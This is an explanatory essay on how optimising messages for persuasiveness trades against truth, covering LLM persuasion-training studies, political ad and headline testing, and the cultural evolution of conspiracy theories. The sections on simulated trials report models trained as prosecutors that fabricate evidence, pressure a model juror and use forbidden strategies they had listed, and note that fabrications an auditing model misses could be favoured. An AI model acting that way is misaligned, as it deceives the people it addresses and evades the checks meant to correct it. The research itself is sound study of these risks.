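In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each model tried to persuade people of a position assigned in advance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people who had talked with a model and people who had not.

The study tested two kinds of persuasion training. In one, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one a reward model scored as most persuasive. In the other, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

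Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, then had a version of the model with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated at 0.84 with the model's. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
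|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Model imitates persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not distinguishable from zero | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use invented information (largest Llama model) | −0.73, not distinguishable from zero | −2.51 |

Without persuasion training, the open Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points. Using the reward model to select their replies made them about a third more persuasive, and made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.63 points, on average, to leading commercial models that already moved opinions by 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' candidate replies were too similar for selecting among them to make much difference.

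The two versions of GPT-4o differed in how OpenAI had trained them, and the details of that training are not public. This difference reduced accuracy far more than the researchers' own persuasion training did, although the study contains no evidence that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply asking it to be persuasive. Under this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

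To estimate the combined effect of these methods, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The AI made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, compared with 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

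Some of the influence lasted. When the researchers contacted participants a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Whether false claims persuade

The most persuasive conversations contained more false claims, but the falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion. They may be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model that has to produce many may run out of facts it can state reliably and start adding doubtful ones.

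Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. Telling the largest Llama model to invent information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

However, the experiment with invented information is a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Suppose a model makes ten claims, and each false claim persuades twice as well as a true one, adding 0.60 points instead of 0.30. Making another 2.5% of the claims false would add less than 0.1 points on average, far too little for the experiment to detect. The comparison across conditions covers a wider range of inaccuracy, but the conditions also differed in other ways that might have hidden an effect.

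False claims can spread even if they persuade no better than true ones. If listeners find both equally convincing, a search for persuasive replies won't filter out falsehoods, and inventing a claim is easier than finding a fact. The by-product explanation also suggests that models can be persuasive without being less accurate. The models that imitated successful conversations became nearly five points more accurate without becoming detectably less persuasive.

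### Training against simulated audiences

Researchers often use language models in place of human judges, but the results may not carry over to people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with records of whether it had. All the models' judgments agreed only slightly with those records. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to how closely an argument stuck to the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

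In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two drafts for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The model then learned from the winning draft. Some versions also learned to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages for five kinds of harmful content, including false claims about products and disinformation. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. For Llama, the other model, the share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

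They also tested one set of results on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Training against a simulated audience had therefore made the text more appealing to real people. Falsehoods can't explain much of that appeal, because the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

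### Simulated trials

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found much larger increases in fabrication. They turned 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey into persuasion games. One model played the prosecutor and a version of Qwen3.5 played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction. The juror reported a probability of conviction after each turn, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the total rise in that probability.

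The fixed list made invented claims easier to detect than in open debate. In one case, Francis Smith was charged with murdering Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith in 1804. According to the evidence, rumours of a ghost had alarmed the area for weeks, and a relative had warned Millwood about his white clothing. During the simulated trial, a model claimed, with no support in the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing.

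In the harder version of the game, the juror began with a 10% probability of conviction. Before training, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised this by an average of 49 percentage points, to 59%. After 100 training steps on other cases, the model raised it by 86 points, to 96%. A model twice the size improved from 37 points to 86. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six.

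The smaller prosecutor used false information in nearly every trial after training against the sceptical juror, and in 73% of trials after training against a juror who began at 50%. The prosecutors also fabricated more when playing an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained in.

Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 arguments to see which strategies were associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the strongest. Honest appeals to logic also did well, and the reward did not depend on whether an argument was honest.

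This seems to conflict with the finding that false claims gave no extra advantage with human listeners. Model jurors may be easier to fool than humans. But the analysis controlled for case difficulty and prompt type, not for the number of claims. With a fixed list of evidence, a prosecutor who wants to make many different claims soon has to invent some. False information could therefore have helped only because it increased the number of claims.

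Other work also suggests that models are easy to talk out of what they know. Wei and colleagues cite *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, a 2026 paper by Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues on models trained to persuade.

The models playing prosecutor did not always seem to recognize that they were inventing evidence. Training made them more prone to invent it and less able to identify it as invented. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. Later versions accepted more of the same fabrications as true, even though the fabrications produced late in training were easier to spot. Models also made more mistakes when asked mid-trial, while playing the prosecutor, than when asked outside the trial.

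### Which remedies helped

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Training the models beforehand on honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, reduced the number by 45% and 16%, respectively. These improvements faded as reinforcement learning rewarded the models for changing the juror's belief. Some models listed the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

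Teaching the models to recognize fabrications didn't solve the problem either. They became almost perfect at identifying false claims when asked, but used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.

Changing the reward worked much better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from it for each kind of unacceptable strategy that an auditing model found in an argument. After 200 training steps, the number of these strategies had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Starting with the honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 72% and 60%. The penalty reduced threats and other pressure more than it reduced false or misleading claims.

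This limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. Training with the penalty alone increased their effect on the juror by 27% and 26%, far less than training without a penalty had. Training with both the penalty and the honest examples increased it by 31% and 48%, and gave both small models a balance of persuasiveness and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

These reductions depend on the auditor's ability to detect false claims. The same Qwen3.5 model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the unacceptable strategies. A fabrication it failed to detect would avoid the penalty and still help win the conviction, so further training could favour such fabrications.

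## How much message testing improves political and commercial persuasion

Political campaigns and companies also search for convincing messages, but they usually test only a few versions of an advertisement or headline on samples of real people. Researchers have collected the results of thousands of these tests, which can be used to estimate how much such a search improves a message.

### How a message test works

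Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ordered from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. Each one went roughly as follows:

1. The campaign uploads several video ads for the same candidate.
2. Swayable recruits voters online.
3. A computer assigns each voter at random to one of the ads or to a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving.
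4. Everyone answers the same questions, for example how likely they are to vote for the candidate, on a scale that the researchers convert to 0–100.
5. The estimated effect of an ad is the average answer of the people who saw it, minus the average answer of the people who saw the placebo.

The campaign can then spend its advertising budget on the ad with the largest estimated effect. The sampled voters are the judge, and the number of ads tested is the size of the search.

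Random assignment gives every ad a similar audience, so any difference in the answers comes from the ads or from chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance will typically shift the average of 225 viewers by 30/√225 = 2 points, and few political ads have an effect that large.

Website owners run the same kind of experiment on their visitors, called an A/B test. These tests usually have no placebo and only compare how often people click on each version.

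### The real gain from choosing the winner

The shrinkage formula gives the gain from such a test. Here *s* is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects and *t* that of the test's errors. If *L*(*n*) is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's estimated lead over the average ad is

apparent gain = *L*(*n*) × √(*s*² + *t*²)

Only a share *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of that lead is real. Multiplying the two gives

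real gain = *L*(*n*) × *s*²/√(*s*² + *t*²)

Suppose a campaign tests 10 messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test error is 2 points. *L*(10) is 1.54 and √(1 + 4) is 2.24, so the winner looks 3.4 points better than the average message but is about 0.7 points better.

The campaign might hope to do better by testing more messages. But if it can afford only 2,250 viewers, each extra message leaves fewer viewers for the others, and the test error grows. With answers that have a standard deviation of 30 points, the results are:

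| Messages tested | Viewers per message | Test error (points) | Apparent gain (points) | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 450 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 225 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 20 | about 112 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | about 22 | 6.3 | 16.1 | 0.4 |

As a campaign tests more messages, the apparent gain keeps rising, but the real gain peaks at about eight messages. A campaign that tested a hundred would think it had found an extraordinary message, but it would gain no more than if it had tested two. A test that drops the weakest messages early and assigns their viewers to the remaining ones would waste less of the sample.

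The "real" gain here is that the message becomes more convincing. A larger sample removes the test error, which comes from sampling voters, but it doesn't correct the voters' own errors of judgment.

### Political advertisements

Hewitt and colleagues used Swayable's complete archive of tests of ads for or against candidates, so no campaign could leave out its failures. The archive covers 617 ads by 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns, shown to more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. The researchers separated the true variation between ads from the variation due to chance. The table applies the gain formula to their estimates, assuming four ads per test (about the archive's average) and a test error of 1 point.

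| Elections | Average effect of an ad on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) | Apparent gain from the best of four (points) | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In the presidential race, even a perfect test of four ads would have gained only 0.3 points. These effects were measured immediately after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in real campaigns.

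The gains look larger in relative terms. The standard deviation of true effects was 0.51 times the average effect, so the best of four ads in a perfect test would be about 50% more persuasive than the average ad, and the best of 25 would be twice as persuasive. That is worth paying for when a campaign is about to show an ad to millions of people. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million and found that the campaigns should spend 10% to 13% of the money on making and testing ads. Richer campaigns gained more because they could afford better tests and had more advertising to improve.

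The simulations assume that differences between ads' effects shrink in the field in the same proportion as the average effect. Hewitt and colleagues know of no direct test of this. But they reanalysed experiments that tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again, so at least part of an ad's advantage lasts.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, found even less difference between ads for a campaign to exploit. During the 2016 presidential election they tested 49 prominent ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. On average, the ads moved opinions of the candidate by a statistically significant 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attack ads worked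 about as well as promotional ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The differences between ads were no larger than chance could explain.

The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem. The average effect of 0.7 points in the 2016 presidential race is close to Hewitt and colleagues' 0.8 for 2020. A true spread of 0.3 points would be almost impossible to detect with weekly samples of one or two thousand people. The larger effects in 2018 came from races for lower offices, where voters probably knew less about the candidates.

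Coppock and colleagues' results also include a winning ad whose effect was overestimated. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects eight figures without changing any conclusion, gives the largest estimated effect on opinions of a candidate as 0.43, nearly nine times the average. A consultant who saw only that experiment might have drawn general conclusions about advertising from it. But the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.07, so shrinkage would put that ad's true effect at roughly 0.1.

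Experiments in real elections support the low estimates. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned voting precincts to receive online ads, which people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share. Aggarwal (2023) found that an $8.9 million advertising campaign among 2 million voters in the 2020 presidential election had modest effects on who voted. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect in general elections was zero, though they had less evidence on television and online ads than on mail, phone calls and canvassing. If the average ad has almost no effect, making it 50% more persuasive adds very little.

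Small effects can still matter in a close race. An extra 0.1 points among 5 million voters is 5,000 votes.

### Why campaigns can't skip the test

A campaign without test results has to rely on its staff's judgment. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues, using 67,215 observations from a survey experiment. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance. Practitioners were more realistic about how small the average effect would be, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Long experience and expertise in the issue didn't improve their predictions.

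In the gain formula, an almost worthless prediction has a very large error *t*, so the real gain is close to zero however many drafts the staff consider. A strategist who writes fifty slogans and keeps the one she finds most convincing can therefore expect it to persuade voters barely better than the average of the fifty.

General rules about persuasion are not much help in predicting which ads will work. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate ads for features that academics or campaigners consider important, such as tone, emotion, the type of messenger and the use of facts. In 39 comparisons across different kinds of election, only pushiness had a consistent and statistically significant effect. Pushier ads improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but this didn't carry over to vote choice. Features that had predicted success in 2018 did not do so in 2020.

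Campaigns therefore can't reuse the results of one search in the next election, which may be why testing has spread. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races in the 2018 cycle and 20 of the 36 closest before the 2022 election. The company says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests in 2025 for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts.

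### Targeting

A campaign that targets its ads runs a separate search for each group of voters. This helps if the groups respond to different messages, but each group's test has fewer viewers. In the example of 10 messages and 2,250 viewers, dividing the sample into four equal groups doubles the test error to 4 points. If all four groups respond alike, the real gain falls from 0.7 points to 0.4, so targeting improves persuasion only when the benefit of matching messages to groups is larger than that loss.

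In a 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues, a small amount of targeting did overcome it. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the design. The researchers first tested many video ads on more than 23,000 people. Each ad promoted either the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) or a universal basic income. They then showed more than 5,000 new people a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or one that a statistical model had selected to suit them.

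Matching ads to a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the ad that performed best overall. Matching on more characteristics, up to four, added no benefit. The benefit of matching differed considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Because the second phase tested new people, a model that had only fit chance results from the first phase would have shown no benefit.

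Language models make it easy to write a different message for every voter, but most experiments have found little benefit from doing so. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 information about some of their 8,587 participants and asked it to write tailored messages. These moved opinions by 4.8 points, compared with 6.2 for GPT-4's best general message, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) reports that AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points in most conditions, and that neither tailoring nor a conversation with the AI was clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. According to the LSE Impact Blog (2025), even very finely targeted climate messages were not uniquely powerful, although climate policy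 should suit targeting unusually well because different groups prefer different policies.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports a more favourable result. People rated ads as slightly more persuasive when AI had tailored them to their personality. But these ratings don't measure how far the ads changed anyone's mind. Tailoring a message also doesn't require a search. GPT-4 had no test results to use, so its choices were guesses about what would appeal to each reader, like the practitioners' guesses.

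### Headlines

Commercial tests can have far larger effects, partly because clicking takes almost no effort. The news site Upworthy tested several combinations of headline and image for every article it published. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) released the records of 32,487 of these experiments. *When curiosity gaps backfire* describes one of the site's early successes, a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". It attracted 17 million views under the new caption "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

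A typical test was much noisier than that story suggests. *LOLA* (2024), a study of ways to run such experiments, reports averages of 4.64 versions per test, and 3,569 views and 54 clicks per version. Chance alone makes a count of 54 clicks vary by about √54, or 7 clicks, which is about 14%. If five versions were equally good, the winner would still look about 16% better than the average.

Even so, many of the differences were real. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) looked for pairs of headlines on the same article whose click rates differed at the usual level of statistical significance. In the later part of the archive, 67% of the experiments contained such a pair. If each experiment had tested four or five equally good headlines, only about 20% to 30% would have contained one by chance. In one test, 1.20% of viewers clicked on a headline about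 a superhero with a mental illness, while 0.27% clicked on another that named Batman and ended in a question. This large gap probably overstates the true difference, because the pair was chosen for its differing click rates, but few political ads could produce a gap close to that size.

Nieman Lab describes an analysis of 22,743 Upworthy experiments in which negative words in a headline raised the click rate and positive words lowered it. A site that always publishes the headline that gets the most clicks will therefore drift towards gloomier headlines even if the news stays the same.

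Testing on more viewers doesn't remove every kind of error. In 2024 Matias reported that 22% of Upworthy's experiments might not have randomized visitors properly. The most likely cause was a fault in how the site stored copies of its pages between June 2013 and January 2014, which may have shown everyone one version for a while and then another. A headline shown at a busy hour could then have beaten a better one shown at a quiet hour, however many people saw each. Seven research teams repeated their analyses without the doubtful experiments, and none of their findings changed materially.

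### Correcting the winner's score

Organizations that trust the winning message's test score will be disappointed when they use the message. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had people rate many short messages that encouraged precautions, and several did better than a standard public health message. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports three studies that tested four of the messages on new people. All four made people more willing to take precautions than no message did, but none consistently beat the standard one. An appeal to reciprocity that had seemed to work in one study showed no significant effect in a nearly identical study about two weeks later. Opinions about the pandemic may have hardened in the meantime, or the earlier success may have been luck.

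The best correction depends on what the company wants to know. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that a company that only wants to choose the best version should compare the ordinary averages, using all its data. To predict how well the chosen version will perform, it should usually use cross-fitting, where it picks the winner with one part of the data, measures it with the rest, and then swaps the two parts. When the versions differ greatly, the winner's ordinary average is accurate enough without correction.

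Large differences seem to be rare. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 website experiments in which the average effect was almost exactly zero and the standard deviation of the effects was 0.043 standard units. By comparison, Berman and colleagues treat 0.2 as small in their simulations. Most companies therefore need the correction. But corrected estimates are noisier, so a company may no longer be able to tell whether a new page beats its existing one.

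Shrinkage uses information from a company's other experiments instead of dividing up the data. Ordinary shrinkage can pull a truly exceptional result too far towards the average, so Mudd describes a version that adjusts the amount for each experiment. On 167 experiments that Meta had repeated, ordinary shrinkage predicted the repeat with 12% less average error than the raw results did, and the adjusted version had 21% less error than the raw results.

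Methods such as shrinkage make forecasts more accurate but usually don't change which message is chosen. If every version has the same test error, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking, so the audience sees the same winning ad and never sees its corrected score.

### Larger searches and the question of truth

The small gains from message testing are some reassurance about searches that try a handful of ads on a few thousand people. They don't put a ceiling on what a larger search could achieve, because every term in the gain formula can change. In the original example, with 10 messages, a true spread of 1 point and a test error of 2 points, the real gain was 0.7 points. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time:

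| Search | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.7 |
| No test error | 1.5 |
| 1,000 messages | 1.4 |
| 1,000 messages and half the test error | 2.3 |
| True spread of 2 points | 2.2 |

Testing a thousand messages on 225 people each would require 225,000 viewers, which few campaigns could afford. A model that predicts the audience's response could replace most of this testing for very little money. Jung and An trained a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, on the results of Upworthy's earlier tests. When they showed it pairs of later headlines that differed clearly in clicks, it picked the winner 86.5% of the time. Without this training, the same model was right 53.7% of the time, and the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. The untrained small model tended to pick headlines phrased as questions, which reduced clicks.

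The trained model was less reliable at picking the best headline from a whole set, which is what an editor would use it for. It was right about 46% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. Upworthy's staff had also written all of the headlines. Someone who generated thousands of new ones and kept the one the model rated highest might end up with a headline that scored well because of the model's errors but didn't interest readers.

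How much the messages vary matters even more than how many are tested, since doubling the variation triples the gain. Professional ads for the same candidate tend to resemble one another, and campaigns discard their strangest ideas before paying to film them. Testing might gain much more than these archives suggest if it could cheaply try very different messages, or build each round on the winners of the last as persuasion training does.

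Few of these studies measured whether the winning messages were true. Hewitt and colleagues' assistants recorded whether an ad used facts but did not rate its accuracy, and a click on a headline isn't evidence that the story is true. The archives therefore can't show how much of a winner's real lead came from merit and how much from judgment error. To separate the two, researchers have to vary truth and persuasiveness independently. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026) uses such a design, presenting people in five European countries with both true and false climate claims and measuring how persuasion techniques affect their agreement with each.

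## Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as products of cultural selection

A search can run without anyone testing messages or training a model. After an assassination, thousands of people guess who was behind it. Others repeat the guesses that catch their attention, often with changes, and forget the rest. A year later, the best-known theory may have outlasted hundreds of rivals, although nobody set out to mislead and most people who passed it on believed it.

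### What selection requires

*Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* lists three conditions for selection, citing the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- **Variation:** items differ from one another.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants leave more offspring than others.

A belief's offspring are the versions that people hold or tell because they heard an earlier one. Conspiracy theories clearly meet the first and third conditions. In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) collected 446,829 Twitter posts about COVID-19 conspiracies from 2020 to 2022 and grouped those that made the same claim. Posts making the same claim varied in their wording, villains and victims. Most claims died out within about a month, but some lasted far longer.

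Heredity is more doubtful. In a transmission-chain experiment, one person reads a short story and repeats it to a second, who repeats it to a third, and so on. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that the original story quickly breaks down. If people changed stories at random, a version that spread well would soon lose whatever had made it spread.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber answers that the changes follow a pattern. People rebuild an idea from what they heard and what they already know, and similar minds rebuild it in similar ways. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake while taking notes. Versions of an idea therefore converge on certain forms, which Sperber calls attractors. This convergence can come from human psychology or from the surroundings,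 such as which other beliefs are already common.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rumour has one version with a villain and one without, and people repeat both equally often. One in five people who repeat the version without a villain add one, and one in twenty who repeat the version with a villain leave him out. If *v* is the share of tellings with a villain, the share in the next round is 0.95*v* + 0.2(1 − *v*). The share settles at *v* = 0.8, so 80% of tellings eventually include a villain, even though neither version is more likely to be repeated.

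Claidière and colleagues treat selection as the special case in which each version mostly produces more of itself. Real rumours probably combine the two processes. If so, a culture resembles persuasion training more than a message test, because each new batch of versions builds on the last and is already biased towards what people find easy to remember or believe.

### Intuitive appeal and built-in defences

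*What makes weird beliefs thrive?* (Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci, 2014) applies Sperber's account to pseudoscience, beliefs that imitate science without its evidence. Scientific institutions reward people for exposing one another's mistakes, so a theory can survive there despite being hard to believe. Outside them, a theory spreads more easily if it agrees with intuition. Homeopathy, for example, fits the intuition that a substance's essence stays in water even after dilution has removed every molecule of the substance. Conspiracy theories fit people's readiness to see intentions behind events, which may have evolved because overlooking an enemy was more dangerous than imagining one.

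A false belief needs more than intuitive appeal to last, because people also care about truth and don't like to look foolish. Phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, had a place in major European universities before the evidence against it drove it to the fringes. Boudry and colleagues argue that a false belief lasts longer if it comes with defences against evidence. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) gives some typical ones: the plotters planted the contrary evidence, they bribed the witness, and the newspaper that found nothing must be part of the plot.

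The likelihood ratio shows how much such a defence can achieve. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that officials arranged a killing. An investigation would find evidence of a plot half the time if there was one, and 1% of the time if there wasn't. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 0.5/0.99, or about one half, and the probability of a plot falls to about 5%.

Now suppose the plotters control the investigators, who would therefore never find anything. The ratio becomes 1/0.99, or almost exactly 1, so the failed investigation no longer counts against the theory. But it barely counts in its favour either, because an investigation of an innocent event would almost always find nothing too. The failure therefore doesn't prove a cover-up, even if the plotters are as powerful as the theory requires. The larger plot was also less probable to begin with, since more people had to join it and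 keep quiet.

Missing evidence supports the claim of a cover-up when the evidence should exist whether or not there was a plot. This is why the eighteen-and-a-half-minute gap in one of President Nixon's tapes was suspicious.

Boudry and colleagues regard these defences as a product of cultural evolution, but they argue from examples and don't measure whether well-defended theories outlast others. A believer can also invent an excuse in a minute, without any cultural selection. The defences also have a drawback, because evidence that can't refute a theory can't settle disputes between its supporters either. Some people who think the 9/11 attacks were a plot now believe that officials spread the "no plane" theory, in which a missile hit the Pentagon, to discredit their movement. Supporters of the "no plane" theory accuse them of helping the cover-up.

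### What animal magnetism lost and gained

Animal magnetism shows how a pseudoscience can change while its claims to success stay the same. In 1774 the physician Franz Mesmer began treating patients in Vienna with magnets. He soon decided that he didn't need the magnets, because his own body could direct an invisible fluid through the patient's. In Paris, his patients sat around a tub and held iron rods sticking out of it. Many had convulsions, which Mesmer considered part of the cure.

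In 1784 a royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin tested Mesmer's supposed magnetic fluid on blindfolded people. They reacted when they wrongly believed that someone was magnetizing them, and didn't react when someone was doing so without their knowledge. The practice continued anyway, and the Marquis de Puységur, one of Mesmer's followers, replaced the convulsions with a calm trance. In the 1840s the surgeon James Braid kept the trance, rejected the fluid and called the result hypnotism.

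Practitioners therefore dropped the magnets, the rods, the convulsions and finally the fluid. They added the trance, and Boudry and colleagues report that practitioners also treated more and more conditions. Patients were just as happy without the instruments, because the benefits came from their own expectations. Selection by patients' satisfaction could therefore remove whatever was inconvenient or unpleasant, but it couldn't reveal that the fluid didn't exist. The blindfold test could reveal this because it separated what patients believed from what the magnetizer did.

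Conspiracy theories seem to gain features more readily than they lose them. *Measuring the Semantic Structure and Evolution of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) reports that online discussion of the flat earth began with creationism and disputes between science and religion, expanded to faked scientific evidence, and later included claims about 5G and vaccines. The chemtrails theory, about the trails that aircraft leave, moved from secret attempts to alter the climate to nanochips in vaccines. The rejection of scientific authority at the centre of both theories hardly changed, and new suspicions about scientists fit easily into a theory that they lie.

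### Which stories survive

According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, people retelling a story in a transmission chain retain negative information better than positive, social information better than non-social, and details that fit a stereotype better than details that contradict it. Many of the same preferences appear when language models summarize the material.

Sharing a post online doesn't require remembering it, which affects what kinds of content spread. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) had 1,080 people retell material from memory in transmission chains, then asked 1,200 others whether they would share the same material. Negative content did better than neutral content in both experiments. Information about threats did better only in the chains, and disgusting details had no advantage in either.

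None of this shows that false stories spread better than true ones. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had rated. Twitter users were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones. False stories were also more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. People who invent news can make it more surprising than reporters can, because they aren't limited to what happened. But fact-checkers choose which stories to examine, so the 70% figure may not apply to news in general.

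Cheng and colleagues measured how long conspiracy claims lasted, counting a claim as dead after 30 days without a post about it. Claims whose wording drifted noticeably in the first 24 hours lasted 27% longer than claims that didn't change, after adjustment for early popularity. Claims that drifted only slightly had no advantage. New wording may renew interest in an old claim. The method of grouping posts might also explain some of the difference, since a claim with varied wording can match more of the posts that appear later.

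Claims whose villain, action or victim changed lasted nearly three times as long as those that stayed the same. This is weaker evidence, because claims that last longer have more time to change. In a small sample of posts, people often simplified a claim or pushed it towards their own opinions. In one pair of posts, a remark about "people who proclaim" something became an assertion about the "biggest hoax in history". In another, the victims changed from young people to children.

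Some of these claims may have been true. The researchers took their search terms from fact-checks published in early 2020, and one of the theories they discuss, that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, remained an open question for years. Later versions placed the leak at laboratories in Winnipeg and Fort Detrick. Because the location can be changed, the theory can spread in places where people distrust different governments, even though at most one location can be right.

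### Mercier's objection

These studies measure attention, memory and sharing, none of which requires belief. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than such findings suggest. People compare what they hear with what they know, consider who is telling them, and usually ignore propaganda and advertising. In his view, false beliefs that harm the people who hold them are therefore rare. The false beliefs that spread widely tend to have little effect on behaviour, or to justify what people already wanted to do.

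One of Mercier's examples is Pizzagate, the rumour that powerful Democrats ran a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. One believer went there with a gun to free the children. Others left one-star reviews, a strange response if they were sure that children were being abused there. Mercier also thinks that rumours of atrocities often give a mob an excuse for violence it already intended.

If he is right, cultural selection often favours stories for reasons other than how convincing they are. A story may spread because it is entertaining, or because repeating it shows which side someone is on. Showing loyalty this way could even favour absurd claims, since only a loyal member would repeat them. A suspicion can also be useful even when it is unlikely to be true. *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power* describes the hypothesis that people evolved to suspect too many plots because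 missing a real one could be fatal. If missing a plot does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of a plot exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

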